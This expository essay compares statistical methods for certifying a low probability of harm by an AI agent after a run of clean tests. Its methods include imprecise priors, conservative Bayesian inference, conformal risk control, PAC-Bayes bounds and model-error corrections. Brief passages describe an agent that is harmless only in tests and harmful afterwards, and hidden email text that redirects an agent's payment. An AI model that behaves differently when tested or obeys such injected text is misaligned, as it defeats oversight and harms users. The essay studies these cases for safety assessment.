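A uniform prior requires a list of colours. If the list is red and not red, the answer is 2 in 8, or 25%. If the list is red, blue and green, it is 2 in 9, and adding yellow, which nobody has drawn, makes it 2 in 10. Walley objected that conclusions from observations should not depend on how we classify the outcomes, especially when we don't know which outcomes are possible.

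This problem is more serious for safety than for marbles. With a uniform prior over "harm" and "no harm", the probability of harm after an agent completes 10,000 tasks without harm is 1 in 10,002. If a more careful assessor divides harm into ten kinds, such as leaking data and deleting files, and uses a uniform prior over the eleven outcomes, the probability of some kind of harm is 10 in 10,011. That is about 1 in 1,000, or ten times as high on the same evidence.

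Walley's solution is a set of Dirichlet priors, a standard family of distributions for the proportions of several outcomes. With two outcomes, these are the beta distributions, which include the uniform and Jeffreys priors. Each prior has an expected proportion t for the outcome of interest and a number s that gives the weight of that expectation, measured in imaginary observations. The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. If the outcome has occurred k times in n trials, each prior gives it a probability of (k + st)/(n + s) on the next trial, so the interval runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

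We add s imaginary trials to the real ones. To get the lower end of the interval, we assume that none of them produced the outcome, and to get the upper end, we assume that all of them did. For the marbles, Lee calculates an interval of 12.5% to 37.5% with s = 2. This interval stays the same however many colours we list.

In the running example k is zero, so the probability of harm on the next task lies between 0 and s/(n + s). The upper end is 1 in 10,001 with s = 1 and 1 in 5,001 with s = 2. Dividing harm into ten kinds changes neither figure. The uniform prior is the member of the set with s = 2 and t = 1/2, so it gives a probability half the upper end for s = 2. With s = 2, the probability of at least one harmful act over the next 10,000 tasks ranges from 0 to 75%.

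The upper end comes from priors that initially made harm almost certain on every task. A clean record lowers even their estimates to 1 in 5,001 because these priors carry only as much weight as two observed harmful tasks. The model therefore places almost no restriction on initial estimates of how dangerous the agent is, but it tightly restricts how fast those estimates change with evidence. It excludes someone whose pessimism rests on a thousand bad experiences with similar agents. It also excludes the optimist who assigns some probability to the risk being exactly zero, although the optimist's answer of 1 in 900 million falls inside the interval. Without a single harmful act, the lower end stays at zero, so the model cannot show that an agent is at least somewhat dangerous.

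### Contaminating a prior

Another method, which statisticians call contamination, starts from a prior that the assessor considers roughly right and lets a critic replace part of it. It comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which calculates how much a conclusion changes as the prior varies within a set. James Berger was a leading contributor to that field.

Suppose the assessor keeps 90% of the uniform prior and lets the critic spread the other 10% over constant failure rates in any way. To find the most extreme answers, we only need to check the cases where the critic puts the whole 10% on a single rate. Spreading it over several rates gives a weighted average of the answers those rates would give one at a time, so it can't be more extreme than all of them.

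The probability of harm on the next task is lowest, at about 9 in 100 million, for a critic who puts the 10% on a failure rate of zero. The clean record then shifts almost all of the posterior probability to that rate, as it does with the optimist's 90%.

A critic who wants the highest probability of harm faces a trade-off, since a higher harm rate is more alarming but makes the clean record less likely. The critic's best choice is a rate of about 5.7 in 10,000. The probability of a clean record at that rate is only 1 in 300, but this is still far higher than under the uniform prior, so the rate gets about 79% of the posterior probability. The probability of harm on the next task is then about 4.7 in 10,000.

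| Share of the prior left open | Lowest probability of harm on the next task | Highest probability of harm on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 10,002 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 9 in 100 million | 4.7 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 million | 6.5 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 900 million | 8.4 in 10,000 |

Leaving 10% of the prior open raises the upper end less than fivefold but divides the lower end by about 1,100. A clean record is strong evidence against high failure rates but hardly any against very low ones, so extra prior weight helps a critic who argues for low rates much more than one who argues for high rates. This asymmetry is convenient because the upper end is the one that matters for safety. The set in the last row contains all three priors from the running example, including the optimist's. The people who hold them disagree by a factor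 of 90,000 about the chance of failure on the next task, yet they can all accept an upper limit of 8.4 in 10,000, as can anyone else whose prior is at least one-tenth uniform.

The upper end of the interval is low largely because the critic is restricted to theories with constant failure rates. If the critic may also put the 10% on the earlier theory that the agent is harmless only in tests and causes harm in one task out of ten afterwards, the upper end for the first real task rises from 4.7 in 10,000 to about 10%, because clean tests do not count against that theory. If the theory predicts harm in every real task, the upper end is 99.9%. The upper end stays low only when the tests could have refuted the critics' theories.

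### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method from software reliability, starts from the prior beliefs an assessor can defend, whereas the two methods so far start from a family of curves or a favoured curve. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that specifying a complete prior usually means assuming more than the assessor knows. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion is sensitive to these extra assumptions, which may be dangerously optimistic.

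An assessor is more likely to be able to justify a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this statement on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least posterior confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.

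Suppose an assessor states prior confidence θ that the true failure rate is no higher than ε. The claim to be tested is that the true rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε. If the true rate is x, the probability of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − x)^n, which falls as x rises. The posterior confidence in the claim is the prior weighted by this likelihood and summed over rates up to p, divided by the same sum over all rates.

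Zhao and colleagues derive the worst prior by making any given prior steadily worse:

1. Divide the rates into those up to ε, those between ε and p, and those above p. The prior's weight within each range can move to a single rate there without changing the posterior confidence, because some rate in the range has exactly the average likelihood.
2. Weight between ε and p supports the claim, but the assessor's statement does not require any weight to be there. Moving it above p lowers the confidence.
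3. The weight θ has to stay at or below ε. It supports the claim least at ε itself, where a clean record is least likely.
4. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, hurts the claim most just above p, since of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one explains the clean record best.

The worst prior is therefore two spikes, with θ at ε and 1 − θ at p (strictly, just above it). The lowest possible confidence in the claim is

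θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. The prior odds are θ to 1 − θ, and the clean record multiplies them by ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n. In the running example, if ε is 1 in 100,000, the multiplier is only about 2.5 for the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but about 20,000 for the claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000.

Suppose three people assign prior probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively, to a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and say nothing else about their priors. The table shows each person's worst-case confidence after 10,000 clean tasks.

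| Claim about the failure rate | Prior confidence 90% | Prior confidence 50% | Prior confidence 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in a million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 71% | 21% |
| At most 3 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 95% | 67% |
| At most 5 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These three people disagree about whether the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the test record has done little to resolve that. But they all accept that it is at most 1 in 1,000. If a regulator requires only the weaker bound, they can agree that it is met without more testing or anyone changing their mind. It therefore helps to look for the strongest claim that all sides already accept before trying to settle a dispute about priors.

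The evidence still has to outweigh the disagreement. A critic who gives the low rates a prior probability of only one in a million starts with odds of a million to one against, and a multiplier of 20,000 brings the worst-case confidence in the 1-in-1,000 claim to just 2%. At the other end, no amount of clean testing supports a claim stricter than ε, as the first row shows. The assessor has said nothing about how the prior is distributed below ε, so the worst case puts all of it above the stricter limit. (How many tests CBI demands in practice is a matter of cost, which comes later.)

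### The worst prior depends on the question

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that a two-spike prior is the least favourable prior for a particular claim among those consistent with the assessor's beliefs. It isn't meant to describe anyone's opinion, and would look absurd if it were, since it treats nearly every failure rate as impossible. A different claim has a different worst prior, so a prior is conservative only with respect to a particular claim.

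Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for the probability of getting through the next m tasks without a failure, which is closer to the question in the running example. One disputant gave a 90% probability to rates of at most 1 in 100,000. When the claim was that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst place to put the other 10% was just above 1 in 1,000. For the probability of harm on the next task alone, the worst place is about 1.1 in 10,000, because the clean record has made higher rates too improbable to contribute much.

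Under this new worst prior, the probability of harm on the next task is about 1 in 72,000. The disputants with 50% and 10% get about 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 8,300, respectively. So the three worst cases differ by a factor of less than nine, and the most cautious is close to the uniform prior's result. All three would exceed a regulator's limit of one in a million.

A harmful act changes the worst prior. Suppose one of the 10,000 tasks had ended in harm, and consider again the claim of at most 1 in 1,000 with 90% prior confidence. The worst prior now puts that 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which the harmful act rules out. That leaves only the remaining 10%, which sits on a rate above 1 in 1,000, so confidence in the claim falls from over 99.9% to zero. Under a uniform prior, it would still be 99.95%.

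To prevent this collapse, the assessor has to assume a minimum failure rate. Zhao and colleagues do so for cars on the grounds that a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect. If we assume that the agent's rate is at least one in a million, the worst-case confidence after one harmful act recovers to 99.5%. This minimum determines whether the claim still holds after the first accident, so the assessor needs to justify it as carefully as the 90%.

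### Bounds over a family of conditions

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research agency, has brought this way of thinking into AI safety by funding a programme on quantitative safety guarantees for AI. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) criticises the usual practice of testing a model on a finite set of questions and releasing it if the rate of unsafe answers is low enough. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a set limit for every condition in an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

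Suppose a trading agent causes harm in 1 task in 100,000 when markets are calm and in 1 task in 1,000 during a crisis. Someone who puts the probability of a crisis at 1% gets an average risk of about 2 in 100,000. Someone who puts it at 10% gets about 11 in 100,000. A bound that holds in both conditions is 1 in 1,000, and it doesn't depend on the probability of a crisis. It's also the upper probability for the set of all priors over the two conditions, since no average of the two risks can exceed the larger one.

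Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. Dalrymple wants world models to be able to express it alongside ordinary probability, because some sets of possibilities come with neither a probability measure nor a natural scale on which to define a uniform one. The thesis therefore proposes to describe uncertainty by convex sets of probability distributions, which include every weighted average of their members. A set with one member represents ordinary Bayesian uncertainty, and larger sets leave more of the probabilities unspecified.

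In one example from the thesis, the specification limits harm that people suffer under an AI controller but would not have suffered if the AI had done nothing. The probability of such harm must be below 1 in 10,000. An AI system would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. People would audit the world model, including the family of conditions, because the proof gives no guarantee if reality lies outside that family.

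The programme has since changed course. In its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building mathematical tools, and its applications now start with cybersecurity.

Ammann still asks for a framework that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists the step from probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic" models among the ways to extend what the tools can verify. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists imprecise probability among the theory teams' specialisms. The new thesis does not repeat the formula about every condition in an infinite family, and it presents imprecise models as a goal not yet reached. The programme is therefore evidence that researchers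 take interval guarantees for AI seriously, but not yet that anyone can produce them for a complicated system.

### Narrow intervals and acceptable ones

Salako and Muhammad distinguish two ways an assessor can use an interval. The first is to check robustness, meaning how small the gap is between the two ends. If the gap is small, the choice of prior hardly matters, so ignorance about it is tolerable. The second is to be conservative and consider only the worse end, in which case the width of the interval doesn't matter as long as that end is acceptable. In decision theory, accepting a system on this second basis is a special case of the worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the set of priors is highest.

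The robustness of a result often doesn't indicate whether the agent is safe enough to approve. With 10% of the uniform prior left open, the ends of the interval for the next task differ by a factor of about 5,000, so the result is far from robust. A regulator who wants the probability of harm to be below 1 in 1,000 can still approve the agent, because the upper end is 4.7 in 10,000. If twenty of the 10,000 tasks had been harmful, Walley's model with s = 2 would give an interval from 2.0 to 2.2 in 1,000. That result would be very robust, but the same regulator would have to reject the agent whichever prior in the set was right.

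For a limit of one in a million, the contaminated prior gives neither result, because the limit falls inside its interval. Some priors in the set would lead to approving the agent and others to rejecting it. An advocate of sets would call this an accurate report of what 10,000 clean tasks can establish.

Dalrymple's thesis includes a robustness check. Its simple model of the race between AI developers needs a probability that mainstream development ends in an accident. Dalrymple uses 50% as the least confident choice, then charts the results for other values. When the probability is low, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the other does. At higher values, cooperation becomes stable, and at the highest, the conflict disappears. Whether the developers can cooperate therefore depends on this probability, and an interval from 0 to 1 would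 leave the question open.

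## The case for doing without a prior: confidence bounds and coverage

An interval over a set of priors still depends on which priors the assessor includes, and the parties can dispute that choice too. Statisticians in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman avoid this dispute by certifying only the testing procedure, which doesn't require anyone's opinion of the agent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual reason, which is that Bayesian predictors need many "unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions" to achieve coverage. Coverage is the proportion of uses in which a stated limit or range contains the truth.

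### Where 3 in 10,000 comes from

For 10,000 clean tasks, the 95% confidence bound was about 3 in 10,000. To derive it for any number n of independent tasks, we find the failure rate r at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 95% describes a rule that sets a limit for every possible test result, so the rule must also include a higher limit for any record with failures (about 4.7 in 10,000 after one failure). The tester can calculate the 95% before the first task, and the results don't change it.

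Car makers use the same calculation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out how it works in ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving. In the standard's example, an emergency brake must not trigger falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. For 95% confidence, the makers divide 3 by the accepted rate to get the distance the car must drive without a false alarm. (The same division produces the RAND Corporation's figure of 275 million failure-free miles for driverless cars.)

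If the brake triggers falsely before the end, the car has failed, and the makers can't simply extend the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run of 10,000 tasks. A developer who keeps rerunning that agent unchanged has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. Someone who sees only the last run can't tell whether earlier runs failed, so the bound is valid only if the tester fixes the plan in advance and reports every run.

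Betschinske and colleagues also note that the calculation assumes a constant rate, independent events, and a test route that covers the relevant situations. Suppose the 10,000 tasks are really 100 batches of 100 near-copies, and all the tasks in a batch succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, and the 95% bound is about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000.

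### Conformal risk control

A confidence bound assesses an agent as it stands, whereas conformal risk control adjusts a safeguard around the agent until the expected loss on the next case is within a set limit. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that use tools such as email and payment software. In one example, an agent is paying an invoice when hidden text in an email redirects the money to another account.

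A detector scores each field of a tool call, such as the recipient or the amount, by how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it. The filter lets a field through if its score is no higher than a threshold τ. The loss is 1 if the filter lets through a field that an attacker has changed, and 0 otherwise. Given n labelled fields and a budget α, the method chooses the highest τ for which

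(total loss on the n fields + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next field is then at most α. If we already knew that field's label, we could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 fields within α. If the fields are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would be at most α. We don't know its label, so the formula adds the largest possible loss, which is 1. This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold lets fewer fields through, so the bound still holds. The argument uses no prior, and it works even with a poor detector, although the filter then blocks more.

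The guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the expected loss can exceed the budget by any amount, up to the largest possible loss. An agent could break the condition by responding to a blocked action with a more dangerous one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to bounded losses that don't meet this condition. Its method uses data from an old policy known to be safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one.

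The smallest budget the formula can certify is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 10,001 for 10,000 clean tasks. Walley's model with s = 1 gives the same upper bound, because it also adds one imaginary harmful case to the record.

This minimum is a serious obstacle for rare kinds of case. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 labelled fields per language model for recipients and similar targets, enough to certify a budget of 1%. They had at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, so the smallest budget they could certify for these averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Pooling all the fields would hide the problem. Targets make up about 12% of fields, so an average violation rate of 1% over all fields could mean a rate of about 8% on targets. Even without a prior, someone has to decide which cases to average over.

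### PAC-Bayes bounds and a prior nobody has to believe

Developers usually test many versions of an agent and release the one that performs best, which may just have been lucky. If a thousand versions all have a failure rate of 5 in 10,000, about seven of them will complete 10,000 tasks without harm. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") account for this selection.

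Before testing, the developer gives each version h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. In the simplest case, where the chosen version has a clean record, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

failure rate of h ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

The proof divides the permitted error δ among the versions in proportion to their weights. A version h whose failure rate is above its limit has at most a δP(h) chance of a clean record. These chances add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for every version at once, including one that the developer picks after seeing the results. With δ at 5% and 10,000 clean tasks, the limit on the failure rate is the familiar 3 in 10,000 for a single version fixed in advance, 9.9 in 10,000 for one of a thousand equally weighted versions, and 16.8 in 10,000 for one of a million.

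The weights P are called a prior, but the bound holds whether or not anyone believes them. Badly chosen weights only make it looser. Disagreement about the weights also changes the bound little, because it depends on the logarithm of the weight. If two people give a version weights that differ by a factor of a thousand, their bounds differ by only 6.9 in 10,000. If they average their weights, neither person's bound for any version rises by more than 0.7 in 10,000. But the weights only divide up the permitted error, so they don't settle how probable it is that an agent is dangerous.

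In the general form, the developer may use a random mixture Q of versions, and the term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to language models used as judges. The data must be independent draws from one distribution, and the certificate covers the judge's average error on further draws from that distribution.

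For large models, the difficulty is getting a bound low enough to be useful. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that an uninformative prior over the huge number of possible prompts can make the bound vacuous when data are scarce. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a useful bound for the language model LLaMA 2 applied to a copy compressed to 2 bits per parameter, not to the original. A buyer would have to check whether the model in use was the compressed copy or the original.

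### Satellites and false confidence

Advocates of coverage also have an argument against posteriors themselves. It comes from *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017), which studies how operators calculate the risk that two satellites will collide.

Two satellites collide if they pass within a distance R, their combined radius, of each other. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position with standard error S. The usual calculation centres a normal distribution on that estimate and takes the fraction of it within R of a direct hit as the probability of collision. That probability is at most 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), a value it reaches when the estimate is a direct hit.

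| Tracking error S, as a multiple of R | Highest collision probability that any data can give |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.005% |

Tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across, so S is normally more than 10 times R. The operator then always calculates a probability of at least 99.5% that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide, and worse tracking raises that minimum. A NASA team treated collision probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk, but once S is more than about 34 times R, no data can produce a probability that high.

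Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Poor data give little reason to believe in a collision, so "collision" gets a low probability. The rest has to go to "no collision", although the data don't support that either.

Their theorem generalises the example to any method that turns data into a posterior with a bounded density. Whatever the true value is, and for any confidence level and frequency below 100%, the method gives some false claim at least that much confidence at least that often. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the posterior almost never gives it much probability. The claim that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it nearly always gets a high probability.

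Such claims can be too contrived to matter. Carmichael and Williams (2018) stress in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* that their existence is not alarming in itself. They find the more extreme cases where the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of several unknowns, such as a ratio or product. The distance between two satellites is also a nonlinear function of their coordinates.

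A similar problem arises in the running example, although the theorem's conditions exclude the optimist's prior because it puts a lump of probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. It then has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without harm, and if it does, the optimist will be more than 99.99% sure that it can never cause harm. The optimist would therefore be almost certain of something false in nine test series out of ten.

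### Is the prior to blame?

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) attribute the problem to combining a vague prior with a nonlinear question. A prior that is flat over positions on a plane gives much more weight to large distances from a point than to small ones, because much more of the plane lies far from the point than near it. They prefer a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but comes from the coverage of confidence intervals, and they calculate it directly for the distance.

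In the example, the satellites collide if they pass within 2 units of each other. The true distance is 1.99, and the estimate is 5 with a standard error of 2.5. The Bayesian posterior assigns a collision a probability of just under 5%, while the confidence distribution assigns it 22%. In repeated simulations, the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only about 5% of cases, however noisy the data.

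Balch and colleagues applied their theorem to most confidence distributions. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem does not apply to this one because it puts a lump of probability on a single value, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, argues that a better prior would not solve the problem, since the theorem covers every prior that leads to a posterior with a bounded density. Martin proposes dropping the requirement that probabilities add up.

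### Martin's upper probabilities

Martin starts from complete ignorance, represented by the set of all priors. We can't learn anything by applying Bayes' rule to that set, so Martin updates in a different way.

For each possible rate r, first measure how well r fits a test result by dividing the probability of the result at r by its probability at the best-fitting rate. Then calculate

π(r) = the probability, if the rate is r, of a result that fits r no better than the actual one.

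This is the p-value of a significance test. The upper probability of a claim is the highest π(r) among the rates that make the claim true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the opposite claim. A claim therefore has a high lower probability only if every rate that contradicts it fits the data badly. Many rates that each fit the data badly can't add up to a high upper probability, as they can to a high posterior probability.

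If a claim is false, the method has at most a 5% chance of giving it a lower probability of 95% or more, and corresponding limits hold at every other level. The chance that it does this for even one false claim is also at most 5%, so the guarantee still holds for claims chosen after seeing the data. A company would gain nothing by searching the results for a flattering safety claim.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, apply the latest form of the method to unbroken runs of success. Here are the results of their formula for 10,000 clean tasks, next to the posterior from a uniform prior:

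| Claim about the failure rate | Martin's lower probability | Probability under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in a million | 0% | 1% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 63% |
| At most 3 in 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The upper probability is 100% in every row because a rate of zero fits a clean record perfectly. The two columns are close, so anyone content with the uniform prior gains little from the new method here. The method's advantage is over an optimistic prior, because it never reproduces the near-certainty that such a prior gives.

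Martin and colleagues also derive a single estimate by minimising the upper expected loss. For runs of up to 30 successes, this estimate mostly falls between those from the uniform and Jeffreys priors. They concede that assuming total ignorance is "quite unrealistic" and are still working on a version that can use partial knowledge.

### What Bayesians reply

A regulator wants to know the failure rate of the particular agent under review. Suppose that 1,000 agents apply for approval, and that 990 have a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 while the other ten have a rate of 1 in 100,000. Each attempts 10,000 tasks. About 18 of the worse agents and nine of the better ones finish without a failure, and all 27 receive a 95% certificate that their rate is at most 3 in 10,000. Two-thirds of those certificates are false. The rule still meets its 95% guarantee, because it set the limit too low for only 18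 of the 1,000 agents. To work out how many certificates are true, the regulator needs a prior for how common the better agents are.

Defenders of coverage can accept this calculation and use such frequencies when they are available, but nobody has them for the first agent of a new kind. A confidence bound can still be computed in that case, but it doesn't answer the regulator's question.

The satellite example is open to the same reply. Balch and colleagues calculate how often an operator misses a collision among encounters that will end in one. A Bayesian is more interested in how many of the encounters declared safe end in a collision. If very few close passes end in a collision, a 99.5% probability of safety may be too pessimistic on average, even though the method misses nearly every real collision. Balch and colleagues allow that a posterior might count as an ordinary frequency if its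 prior was one. An operator who cares about missed collisions could also keep the posterior and respond to much smaller collision probabilities, but they found that the right alarm level would differ for every encounter.

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, make the related complaint that conformal methods control the loss averaged over many data sets that nobody has seen. An agent that causes harm in one task out of five has almost no chance of passing 10,000 tasks and then causing harm on the next, but only because it would almost never pass. If it did pass, its chance of causing harm on the next task would still be one in five.

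Snell and Griffiths replace the average with a distribution for the expected loss. In the running example, its mean is 1 in 10,001, the conformal figure, and its 95th percentile is 3 in 10,000, the classical confidence bound. They present the result as a worst case over priors, but it can't cover a prior that puts all its probability on one failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000, because no test result can change that prior.

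Exchangeability is itself a disputable assumption. By de Finetti's theorem, an assessor who treats an unlimited series of tasks as exchangeable gives zero weight to any theory in which the failure rate drifts or the agent behaves differently when tested. Rahman and colleagues speak of a certificate only if the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones or they have recalibrated the filter on new data. Otherwise they report only how often the filter stayed within its budget.

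Testers can sometimes guarantee exchangeability by design. If they draw 10,000 tasks at random from a fixed stock of a million, the tested tasks are exchangeable with the rest of the stock, whatever anyone believes about the agent. They can't do the same for next year's tasks, because those can't be sampled yet.

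## The case against trusting the number: the model itself may be wrong

Any estimate of the harm an agent will cause next year depends on an assumption about how the future will resemble the tests. Sceptics argue that the chance that such an assumption is wrong is often far greater than the risk stated on a safety certificate, and that the certificate is therefore a poor guide to the real risk.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

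Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. The total probability is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

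In the running example, suppose the optimist and the holder of the uniform prior both accept the same small chance that the whole calculation is wrong, for instance because the failure rate isn't constant. The optimist's probability of harm on the next task rises from 1 in 900 million to just over 1 in a million, while the other's rises only from 1 in 10,002 to about 1 in 9,900. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of 90,000 to about 100, although neither has changed their prior over failure rates.

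One objection is that a flaw in the model could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative figure is higher. If the calculated risk were 10%, correcting for possible flaws would hardly matter.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too optimistic. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite dose errors in 1% to 2% of hospital drug administrations, and mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. These rates are only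 loosely relevant, since a rounding error rarely overturns a safety argument. But in the example above, the flaw term falls to one in a billion only if one argument in a million is flawed, which is a thousandth of the low end of the retraction estimate.

### The collider cases

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would turn the Earth into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying stars, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

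The safety case did contain a flaw. Nobody can observe a world in which their own planet has been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger. But the episode shows that experts can miss a flaw in a safety argument that people are already relying on.

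Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable risk for the Large Hadron Collider. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They know of no good argument for a figure that low.

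Independent arguments make a safety claim more reliable, because all of them would have to fail for the claim to be wrong. Physicists gave several reasons not to fear black holes from the collider, including that they should evaporate at once and that, if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars we can still see. *Probing the Improbable* praises this approach but does not treat the safety report as conclusive. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the black hole analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Any realistic chance of a flaw in the argument is larger than a calculated risk that small.

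*Probing the Improbable* may itself be mistaken, by the same reasoning. But even someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong and the one-in-a-billion estimate can be taken at face value should raise that estimate to about one in 10 million.

### What a formal proof leaves out

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation, any of which can be wrong. The calculation was wrong in a standard Java search routine, which had a bug that appeared only with very large lists and went unnoticed for nine years. The model was wrong in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The theory was wrong when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew of radioactive heating.

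A computer-checked proof guards against calculation errors. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the theory is adequate, a 99% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99.9% chance that the calculation is correct. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 1.2%. Making the calculation perfect reduces this only to 1.1%, because most of the doubt is about the model.

The main complaint against formal verification as a route to safe AI is that the model itself may be wrong. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered the code, not whether the rover would land safely. For DNA screening, the world model has to predict what a sequence will do in a living body. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI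 may make that progress much faster, but any mistakes in the biology would still carry over into the proof.

Better prediction may not be enough either. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without showing what would happen to a particular car if visibility fell or a sensor got worse. Safety claims depend on the answers to such causal questions, and on operating limits that current world models often don't represent.

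### Leaving model-land

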